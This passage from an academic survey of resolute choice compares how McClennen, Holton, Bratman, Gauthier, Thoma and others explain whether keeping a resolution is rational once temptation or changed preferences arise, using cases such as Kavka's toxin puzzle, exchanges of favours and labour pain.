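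Not reconsidering would benefit the agent in a toxin case, but Holton does not think this makes it rational. He points out that almost nobody meets such a case, so a habit of sticking to pointless resolutions would be unlikely to bring any general benefit. The agent also cannot decide to make an exception once she recognises a toxin case, because by then she is already reconsidering. To show when the habit would make sense, Holton imagines a world where the perverse god gives the necessities of life only to people who intend to undergo suffering that will be pointless by the time it comes. Parents there would bring up their children not to reconsider such intentions, and Holton thinks the resulting habits would be perfectly rational.

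In that world, Holton's well-trained agent and McClennen's resolute agent would both pass the machine's test and drink. McClennen's agent could think through whether to drink and conclude that she should. Holton's agent drinks because she doesn't reconsider, and if she did, she should decide not to drink. In the actual world, where the offer comes at most once, McClennen's agent can still win the money, but Holton's has had no chance to form the habit she would need.

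Critics of McClennen's verdict have focused on the step from rationally forming an intention to rationally carrying it out. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both McClennen and Gauthier on this step. Levy, whose main target is Gauthier, attacks it in detail, arguing that the intention to drink is rational because it brings a million dollars, but that this rationality does not transfer to drinking, which brings only pain. Treating the intention as a promise to oneself does not help either. A promise made only to get rich creates at most a practical obligation, grounded in the agent's own interests, and in the afternoon she serves those interests better by breaking it. Levy concludes that a rational course of action can include an irrational act.

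McClennen can reply that Levy judges the drinking only by what is still to come. Separability requires this, but McClennen rejects separability, so he is not contradicting himself. Levy's point about parity is harder to dismiss. If a plan is rational because its results are better than those of the alternative plan, it seems that an act should be rational or irrational on the same basis, and McClennen needs to explain why the act's rationality should depend on the plan's instead.

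Levy lists both Holton and McClennen among those who think drinking the toxin is rational, citing a few pages of Holton's "Rational Resolve". Elsewhere, Levy cites the first of those pages for the opposite claim, that drinking is irrational even if the intention was rational. Both citations make sense if Holton is answering two questions, because he can agree with McClennen about an agent who has the right habit and never reconsiders, and with Levy about an agent who reconsiders.

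### An exchange of favours

Holton considers exchanges of favours a more realistic case of the same kind. Two people would both gain if each did something onerous for the other, but one has to go first. Once she has done her part, the other has what he wanted and, if he cares only about himself, no reason to do his. If she foresees this, she won't start, and both lose the benefit.

Holton answers that people need to develop a tendency not to reconsider their resolutions to reciprocate, and to get others to recognise that they have it. Occasions for returning favours are common, unlike offers from eccentric billionaires, so people can acquire the habit and benefit from it. He adds that the habit fits with ordinary morality. People expect someone who has received his half of a bargain to deliver the other half without further thought, and may think less of him for deliberating even if he comes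 to the right answer. He should still reconsider if something far more important comes up or if he realises that keeping the bargain would be very wrong.

McClennen reaches the same practical conclusion, but his agent need not avoid deliberating. In the abstract of *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) argues that people often stand to gain by treating the rules of a shared practice as real constraints on choice. Standard theory lets them treat a rule only as a "maxim", which leaves them with a second-best outcome. On McClennen's approach, the person who has received his favour can ask whether to return it and still find good reason to do so, because he prefers the completed exchange to no exchange.

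On both accounts, a resolute person benefits from an exchange of favours only if the other person can tell that he is resolute. Bratman makes a similar point about lunch appointments: people are more willing to make plans with someone, and to go out of their way to keep them, if they know that he doesn't readily reconsider. A reliable person may get no offers if others can't tell that he is reliable, and an unreliable person who looks reliable may receive a favour without returning it. Holton's resolute person doesn't look for chances to avoid returning a favour, since looking would already be reconsidering. McClennen's resolute person may notice such a chance, and if he would have received the favour even without being resolute, being resolute doesn't make him better off in that exchange.

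### Bratman's exchange with McClennen

Bratman also thinks that not reconsidering can be reasonable because of its long-run benefits. Suppose someone has decided to go to a play and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than she expected. Reconsidering takes time and may upset her other plans. People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider, and mostly follow habits. If her habits lead her to buy the ticket without reconsidering, and those habits serve her well enough in the long run, Bratman considers it reasonable for her to see the play, even if she would have chosen a concert after thinking it over. His argument is two-tier because he judges her action by the habit behind it.

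Arguments of this kind are open to an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism. Rule utilitarianism judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the rules. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has good consequences, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do more good than keeping it. Someone who accepts the rule only because of its consequences seems to have no reason to follow it here, and Smart called following it anyway "superstitious rule-worship".

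Bratman restricts the two-tier argument to avoid a similar worship of habits. If it is obvious to an agent that she would do better to abandon her plan, even allowing for the drawbacks of reconsidering, then she must reconsider unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgment. Anyone who has already collected the million dollars can see that she would do better not to drink the toxin. Bratman therefore thinks McClennen needs an unrestricted two-tier argument, on which an agent should follow a beneficial policy in every case it covers.

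McClennen replied in a 1993 comment written with DeHelian, which Holton recommends as a simple presentation of McClennen's view. They deny that the 1990 book argues for the unrestricted version. They say that their alternative also reduces Smart's problem, and that nothing in Bratman's central analysis of plans and intentions prevents him from adopting it.

The denial is plausible because, as Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen gives the later self her own incentive to respect the earlier resolve, so she has benefited from the rule she obeys. But McClennen measures that benefit against what she would have had as a sophisticated chooser, while Bratman asks what she could gain by abandoning the plan now. By Bratman's measure, drinking the toxin still looks like habit worship, so the dispute continues, but it is now about which comparison to use.

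The two sides also disagreed briefly about artificial agents. Bratman conjectured that the unrestricted argument might suit the designer of a machine, who can choose a policy for its overall results without also having to justify each act. DeHelian and McClennen saw no need to apply different standards to artificial and human intelligence.

On the toxin puzzle, Holton stands between Bratman and McClennen. He notes that Bratman had already distinguished refusing to reconsider from refusing to revise, but didn't use the distinction to solve the puzzle because he was convinced that drinking the toxin must be irrational. Holton is willing to say that, given the right habits, it could be rational never to reconsider whether to drink. He and Bratman are closer on ordinary temptation. A smoker who knows that cravings distort her thinking has a special reason to distrust her judgment when it seems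 obvious that she should smoke, so Bratman's restriction need not force her to reconsider. The agent with the toxin has no such reason, since she understands her situation as well in the afternoon as she did at midnight.

### Five points of comparison

| Question | McClennen | Holton |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps the agent to her plan? | Reason | Willpower, or habit once she no longer needs effort |
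| Must she actually have made a resolution? | Not always; what she would have resolved may count | Yes |
| What should she do if she reconsiders? | Carry out the plan if it still meets his conditions | Whatever then seems best, which may mean dropping it |
| What justifies persistence? | The plan's benefit to her earlier and later selves | The general benefit of a habit of not reconsidering |
| Which cases does the account cover? | Temptation, the toxin, exchanges and gambles | Mainly temptation, and other cases where such a habit would pay |

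In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, Piper agrees with McClennen that resolute choice is an exercise of reason, not of will or resolve in the ordinary sense. But Piper thinks it also takes memory, because when the time comes to act, the agent has to remember how the original plan compares with what she is now inclined to do and with the costly precommitment she would otherwise have needed. Holton would think this dangerous for a tempted agent, because it comes close to working through the merits again.

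On Holton's account, someone who made no resolution has nothing to protect from reconsideration, so she cannot be weak-willed in giving in. McClennen cautiously allows for what she would have resolved, and Piper takes the idea much further. In an example from *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Phoebe must drive Timothy to the hospital as if she had already committed herself to doing so, when she had committed herself only to being his friend. Even McClennen's version works only where it is clear what the agent would have resolved. The television watcher has only one plan that passes McClennen's test, so it is clear what she would have resolved. The smoker has many possible dates for quitting, and until she picks one there may be no fact about whether she would have resolved to refuse this morning's cigarette.

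The accounts differ most over an agent who reconsiders her resolution. Holton allows the resolution to count for something in her deliberation, for example because breaking it might damage her willpower. But that damage would be a future consequence, which even an agent who accepts separability can take into account. So once deliberation has begun, Holton comes close to accepting separability, the rule McClennen wrote his book to reject.

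This also affects the gambling cases, which involve no obvious temptation. The agent who plans to gamble on $2,500 knows that she will prefer the sure $2,400 if she reaches the second choice. If she forms an intention partly to defeat that preference, it fits Holton's definition of a resolution. But the preference follows from her settled attitude to risk, and she has no particular reason to think that her judgment at the second choice will be distorted. If she reconsiders, Holton's account gives her no reason to turn down the $2,400. Similarly, if the agent with Jaffray's urn reconsiders after the coin toss, she will bet on red and lose the bonus. McClennen would tell both agents to keep to their plans. Holton could say the same only if such choices were common enough for people to develop a habit of not reconsidering them.

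## Whether resisting is rational once preference or judgment has shifted

McClennen and Holton both defend resoluteness partly by its benefits, but an agent whose preferences have shifted may no longer see them as benefits. Thoma bases an objection to McClennen and David Gauthier on this point in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*. Thoma mentions Holton only in a footnote, as someone who discusses the same problems in terms of judgments, so applying the objection to him goes beyond Thoma's argument.

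### Gauthier and the single exception

Instrumental rationality means serving one's own ends well. Rational choice theorists usually assume, often without saying so, that an agent's preferences over outcomes set the standard for doing so. Thoma calls this assumption preference-based instrumental rationality. If it is right, someone who at t2 prefers a second episode seems irrational if they stop after one.

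Gauthier answers this in a 1994 paper with a two-tier argument. He holds that an act is rational if the best deliberative procedure recommends it, even if another act would better serve the agent's preferences at the time. In his example, from Hume, two farmers, A and B, could help each other harvest. A's field ripens first, so B has to help first, and he will do so only if A can sincerely assure him that A will help in return.

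Gauthier therefore tells A to compare how well he will do if he keeps his assurance with how well he would have done if he had never given it. If keeping it would leave him worse off, he may do as he prefers. Otherwise he should keep it. Without the assurance A would have harvested alone, which is no better for him than exchanging help, so he should help B.

By the same procedure, the television watcher should stop, because without a resolution she would have left the television off, and even at t2 she prefers one episode to none.

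But the farmers want the same things throughout, so there is a fixed standard for judging which procedure is best. The television watcher's preferences change, and on the preference-based assumption the standard changes with them. Gauthier's procedure gives the best result by her t1 preferences, but Thoma argues that by her t2 preferences, a better procedure would have let her resolve to watch two episodes and then watch both. So when she has to stop, she does not rank the procedure that requires her to stop as best.

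In 1997 Gauthier tried a different procedure, based on "vanishing point preferences", which concern how to choose in similar situations in the future. Even while a viewer wants to watch a second episode today, she may want to watch only one tomorrow, and she would much rather always resist than always give in. Thoma replies that the viewer would like a procedure with just this one exception even better. Nothing in instrumental rationality requires her to treat similar cases alike. People who never make exceptions may do better in life, but she would then prefer a policy of making no exceptions after this one.

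Gauthier could answer, as McClennen does, that someone willing to make the exception would never have switched the television on. But by t2 she has already watched the first episode and keeps that benefit whatever she does next.

### Cooperation between an agent's selves

McClennen's test of intrapersonal optimality takes into account the agent's preferences at every time, rather than a single set. Thoma doubts that this can be a standard of instrumental rationality, because an agent may not care what she wanted an hour ago or will want tomorrow. If she cared enough about those preferences at t2, she would rank stopping first, and in the example she does not. Thoma therefore takes McClennen to be describing a kind of cooperation between the agent's earlier and later selves, who each have a reason to do their part because each stands to gain.

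If these selves are separate people who exist one after another, the self at t2 has to keep a resolution that somebody else made. Thoma compares this later self to a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break, and comes back to find that his neighbour has finished it in the hope of getting help in return. The farmer gave no assurance that he would help, so unless he cares about being nice or about social norms, his own ends give him no reason to reciprocate.

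Suppose instead that the selves are one person at different stages. She is then cooperating with someone who has changed her mind about the terms. If farmer B suddenly comes to dislike A and no longer wants his help, it would be bizarre for A to insist on giving it.

McClennen needs the later self to be close enough to the earlier one to recognise the resolution as her own, but not so close that her new preferences simply replace the old ones. Thoma doesn't see how both conditions could hold. Bratman and Holton arguably show how the first could, since on their view an intention can outlast the desire behind it and still belong to the agent. But that does not yet give the agent a reason to keep the intention after she has changed her mind.

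McClennen's test is also limited because the tempted self benefits from resoluteness only when she likes the alternative even less than resisting. In Holton's example, someone decides in the morning to work that evening. If she cannot bind herself, sophisticated choice leads to an evening off, which is what she will want by then. Working would leave her worse off by her evening preferences, so the plan to work fails the test. It would pass if she would otherwise have had a friend lock her in the library, and in the evening would rather work at home than there.

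### If the agent's real concerns stay the same

Thoma herself suggests giving up the preference-based assumption. A preference might be a summary of everything the agent cares about, and under temptation it might be a bad summary. If the agent's underlying desires favour one episode throughout, then stopping at t2 is rational because it serves those desires, and she needs neither Gauthier's procedure nor McClennen's cooperation to justify it. As Thoma says, it remains difficult to explain how people can be motivated to do what is rational, and Holton's account of willpower is meant to explain this. But if the agent's underlying desires also shift, the earlier objections apply again, and instrumental rationality cannot require her to have stable desires.

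Thoma allows that the two-tier argument works in one special case, where what the agent cares about leaves her ranking partly open, so that both her t1 ranking and her t2 ranking would be acceptable at every point. If she switches rankings and chooses sophisticatedly, she watches nothing, which is worse than one episode on either ranking. A procedure of sticking to one acceptable ranking would prevent this, so there is a stable standard by which the procedure is better. Thoma thinks that only some real temptations are like this, if the idea is coherent at all. Holton's smoker might be an example, since her concerns rule out never quitting but do not seem to determine whether she should quit today or next week.

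People can also defeat their own aims without any shift in preference. Williamson (2024), in *Managing Temptation*, describes a writer with thirty days to finish a paper. However many days the writer spends on a video game, he or she would prefer to spend one more, but would rather play on no days than on all thirty. Following these preferences day by day produces no paper. The writer therefore plans to stop after ten days, and Williamson lists McClennen's and Gauthier's rules among those that support keeping to the plan. But the principle Williamson finds common to these rules requires an agent to carry out a plan only if her preferences and beliefs have not changed, a condition the writer meets but the television watcher doesn't.

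### Whether the agent's judgment has actually changed

Holton faces a similar problem about judgments. In "Rational Resolve" (2004), he accepts that temptation leads people to revise their beliefs about what is best, and that this isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who keeps her resolution then seems to act against her current belief. Holton answers that she can rationally avoid reconsidering both what she will do and what it would be best to do. A resolute agent's judgment therefore has only the potential to change. The television watcher would conclude that a second episode was best if she thought about it, but she doesn't. In "Inverse Akrasia and Weakness of Will", Holton describes this as the difference between an actual judgment and a disposition to judge, and uses it to argue that strong-willed people need not be akratic.

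This meets Thoma's objection only in part. People can avoid forming a new judgment by not reconsidering a question, but they can acquire a new preference without deliberating. If the watcher's present preferences are the standard for judging her habit of not reconsidering, they already count against stopping, and she would prefer a habit that made an exception for tonight. But Holton need not accept that standard. He measures the value of the habit by people's success in achieving their long-term goals, and a goal can stay the same while a preference shifts.

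Holton's 2004 answer also doesn't cover someone whose judgment has already changed. When the first episode ends, the watcher might be convinced, without having deliberated, that her work can wait. Or she might reconsider briefly, decide to watch another, and then hesitate. Declining to reconsider at that point would only preserve her new judgment. If she stops watching anyway, she is akratic, and Holton can offer her little reason to stop, since he thinks that someone who has reconsidered should do what then seems best. His answer works for people whose judgment has not yet shifted, but he says himself that temptation typically involves such a shift, so there may be many people it doesn't help.

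*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests how resisting could be rational for some people whose judgment has shifted. Someone who gives in disagrees with her earlier self, and that disagreement might undermine her justification for the later judgment, much as a doctor might lose confidence in a diagnosis on learning that a good colleague disagrees. This is plausible if she has reason to think her later self is less reliable, for example because she is craving a cigarette. Without such a reason, the disagreement counts equally against her earlier judgment. If only her tastes have changed, there may be nothing for either self to be wrong about.

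### Expected regret

Bratman's answer appeals to what the agent will think later. In his example, Ann wants to read after dinner and knows that she won't be able to concentrate if she has a second beer. After the first, she briefly prefers another beer to the book. On Bratman's no-regret condition, it matters that at the end of the evening she would be glad to have kept to her plan and would regret having abandoned it. The condition distinguishes temptation from the toxin puzzle, because someone who collects the million dollars and doesn't drink the toxin has nothing to regret.

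Thoma could reply that if Ann cares at dinner about her later regret, her preferences should already reflect it, and she still prefers the beer. If she does not care, her regret gives her no instrumental reason to refuse the beer. But in *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014), Bratman looks for norms of rational planning, which need not come from her preferences at that moment. *Resolution and Resolve*, a later discussion of Ann's case, also does not assume that her preferences at each moment determine what is most rational for her to do.

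Bratman also asks about regret at the end of the plan, which for Ann is the same evening. It isn't obvious why her view then should count for more than a later view that takes in more of her life. *Repenting Hyperopia*, a paper on consumer research, reports that people increasingly regret having chosen virtue over pleasure as time passes. Their guilt about indulgence fades, while the feeling of having missed out persists and often grows. The research did not test Bratman's condition, but it suggests that someone who regularly gives up pleasure for work could be glad the next morning and sorry ten years later.

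### Resolutions as reasons

On another approach, the resolution itself gives the agent a reason to act. Angela Sun, in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, begins with Sartre's gambler, who resolves to quit but finds the next day that his resolution has no hold on him and changes his mind about what he should do. Sun argues that the general benefits of being resolute do not explain what is wrong with this particular lapse, since one slip need not ruin him.

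In Sun's view, the gambler's resolution gave him an additional reason not to gamble, much as a promise would. Both create expectations that people can plan around. Someone who resolves to watch one episode tonight can set aside less time for writing tomorrow. Sun adds that a resolution usually gives a stronger reason than the desires that temptation produces, because it better represents where the agent stands, an idea Sun takes from Bratman. The gambler is therefore mistaken about what he has most reason to do, and acting against his new judgment may be more rational than following it. Sun cites Nomy Arpaly's point that if anorexia leads a person to judge that she shouldn't eat cake, eating it anyway doesn't obviously make her more irrational.

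If Sun is right, an agent can reopen the question, count her resolution among her reasons, and rationally keep to it, as McClennen wanted. But the person who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it, and at t2 the television watcher is both. Like the farmer who no longer wants help, she may be happy to release herself from the resolution. Sun could reply that a release given under temptation does not reflect the agent's real position. That seems right about the gambler, but the argument then depends on the claim that his resolution represents him better than his present preference does, and the comparison with promises does not establish that claim.

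Bales and Handfield (2021), in *Resolutions provide reasons*, make the more qualified claim that a resolution gives a reason if it is rational both to form it and to retain it. In their example, the Cookie Monster resolves to eat cookies only on weekends, because temptation makes him believe, falsely, that he can stop after one. Agents like him do better if their resolutions move them. When someone succeeds through her actions, that is some evidence that she is acting rationally, and a rational agent is moved by what she really has reason to do. So there is some evidence that resolutions are reasons.

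Bales and Handfield think that resolutions give second-order reasons, which change how much other reasons count. If a friend consents to a slightly painful prank, the pain may no longer count against it. Similarly, the Cookie Monster does not weigh his resolution against the taste of the cookie, because the resolution makes the taste irrelevant. Bales and Handfield avoid the usual bootstrapping objections by denying that a foolish resolution gives any reason. Unlike McClennen, they think that even if someone could rationally resolve to drink Kavka's toxin, she should abandon the resolution once it has served its purpose.

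Bales and Handfield's account requires that it be rational to retain the resolution, but this is what is in dispute when an agent's preferences have shifted. They offer no general theory of when it is rational and rely on clear cases, such as giving up a resolution to jog after breaking both legs. The Cookie Monster's case is also clear, because his new belief is false and he still wants to protect his health. The television watcher's case is unclear if she now really cares more about the programme than about her work. In a footnote, Bales and Handfield suggest that resolutions may provide reasons only to agents who cannot prevent reconsideration, in which case their account would apply where Holton's no longer does.

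### Resolve as a rational capacity

Holton also proposed provisional rules in "Rational Resolve", which Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, quote and criticise. It is rational to tend not to reconsider:

- when facing the very temptations that the resolution was designed to overcome
- when one's judgment will be worse than it was when one made the resolution

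It is rational to tend to reconsider:

- when the reasons for the resolution no longer hold
- when circumstances differ importantly from those one expected
- when the original reasoning contained an important mistake

Holton accepts that these rules can conflict and thinks people have to learn from experience which to favour. Cohen and Handfield object that this makes rationality too easy. Someone about to undergo a painful medical procedure is probably a worse judge than she was at home, but she has also learned that she fears pain more than she realised. Going ahead and backing out would each follow from a different beneficial habit, so on Holton's account either would be rational. Holton could keep refining the rules until following them always led to the more beneficial act, but he would then be judging each act by its benefits, which a two-tier account is meant to avoid.

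Cohen and Handfield propose that resolve is a rational capacity separate from the capacities to judge what is best and to intend accordingly. They illustrate this with Rosemary, who decides to have an abortion against her moral judgment and leaves the clinic because she fears the pain. She ends up doing what she thought right, but they consider her weak-willed twice, first in forming the intention and then in abandoning it. They agree with Holton that resolve works by stopping deliberation, but they think people need it to be agents at all. Someone who reopened every question, like the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, would never act on their judgments, and this would be a failure of agency even if it did them no harm.

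On Cohen and Handfield's account, resolve is for cases where someone's judgment changes only because the temptation is now close, or where her reasons never favoured one option. She should give up her resolution when her reasons really change, for example if she planned to take up jogging and learns that it has few health benefits. Cohen and Handfield base these limits on what benefits typical people, so someone who happens to benefit from giving in is still irresolute.

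Thoma's objection does not apply to this account, because the account does not depend on what the agent prefers at t2. But it also gives up McClennen's aim of showing that resoluteness serves the agent's own preferences. A person may need some resolve to be an agent, but she is still one if she watches a second episode. Cohen and Handfield admit they may not be able to defend the account conclusively.

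### When the later preference has the better claim

These answers mostly start from cases in which the earlier view is worth keeping. Thoma uses an example from Chrisoula Andreou where that is doubtful. A woman makes a well-informed resolution not to have an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Thoma suggests that the woman's preference during labour may reflect what she truly cares about better than her resolution did, in which case instrumental rationality may require her to give in.

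Suppose that once the baby is born, the woman again wishes to have refused the epidural. Her preferences then follow the same pattern as the television watcher's, so we cannot conclude that a preference is a distortion just because it is temporary. Bratman's condition would favour holding out, since she will regret having the epidural. Holton's first rule would too, because her resolution was meant to withstand pain, though he could reply that a habit of ignoring severe pain does people no good in general. Sun can say that the pain outweighs the resolution, but only by treating the woman's wish for relief as more than a product of temptation.

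McClennen's test does better when she cannot bind herself in advance. Sophisticated choice then leads to the epidural, and refusing it would leave her worse off by her preferences in labour, so she has no case for being resolute. But suppose she would otherwise have arranged to give birth at home, where she could not have an epidural, and in labour would rather be in a hospital without one than at home. Her plan to refuse would then pass the test. It is hard to believe that whether she should endure the pain depends on what she would otherwise have arranged.

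A more plausible difference between her and Sartre's gambler is what each can appreciate at the time. The gambler resolved to quit because of financial ruin and his family's disappointment, and at the table he feels these reasons only faintly. The woman in labour knows better than before how bad the pain is, though she may be less able to remember why she wanted to do without the epidural. If her reason was a medical risk to her or the baby, she still has a strong reason to keep her resolution. If she mainly wanted to find out whether she could bear the pain, she now has good evidence that she would prefer to have the epidural.
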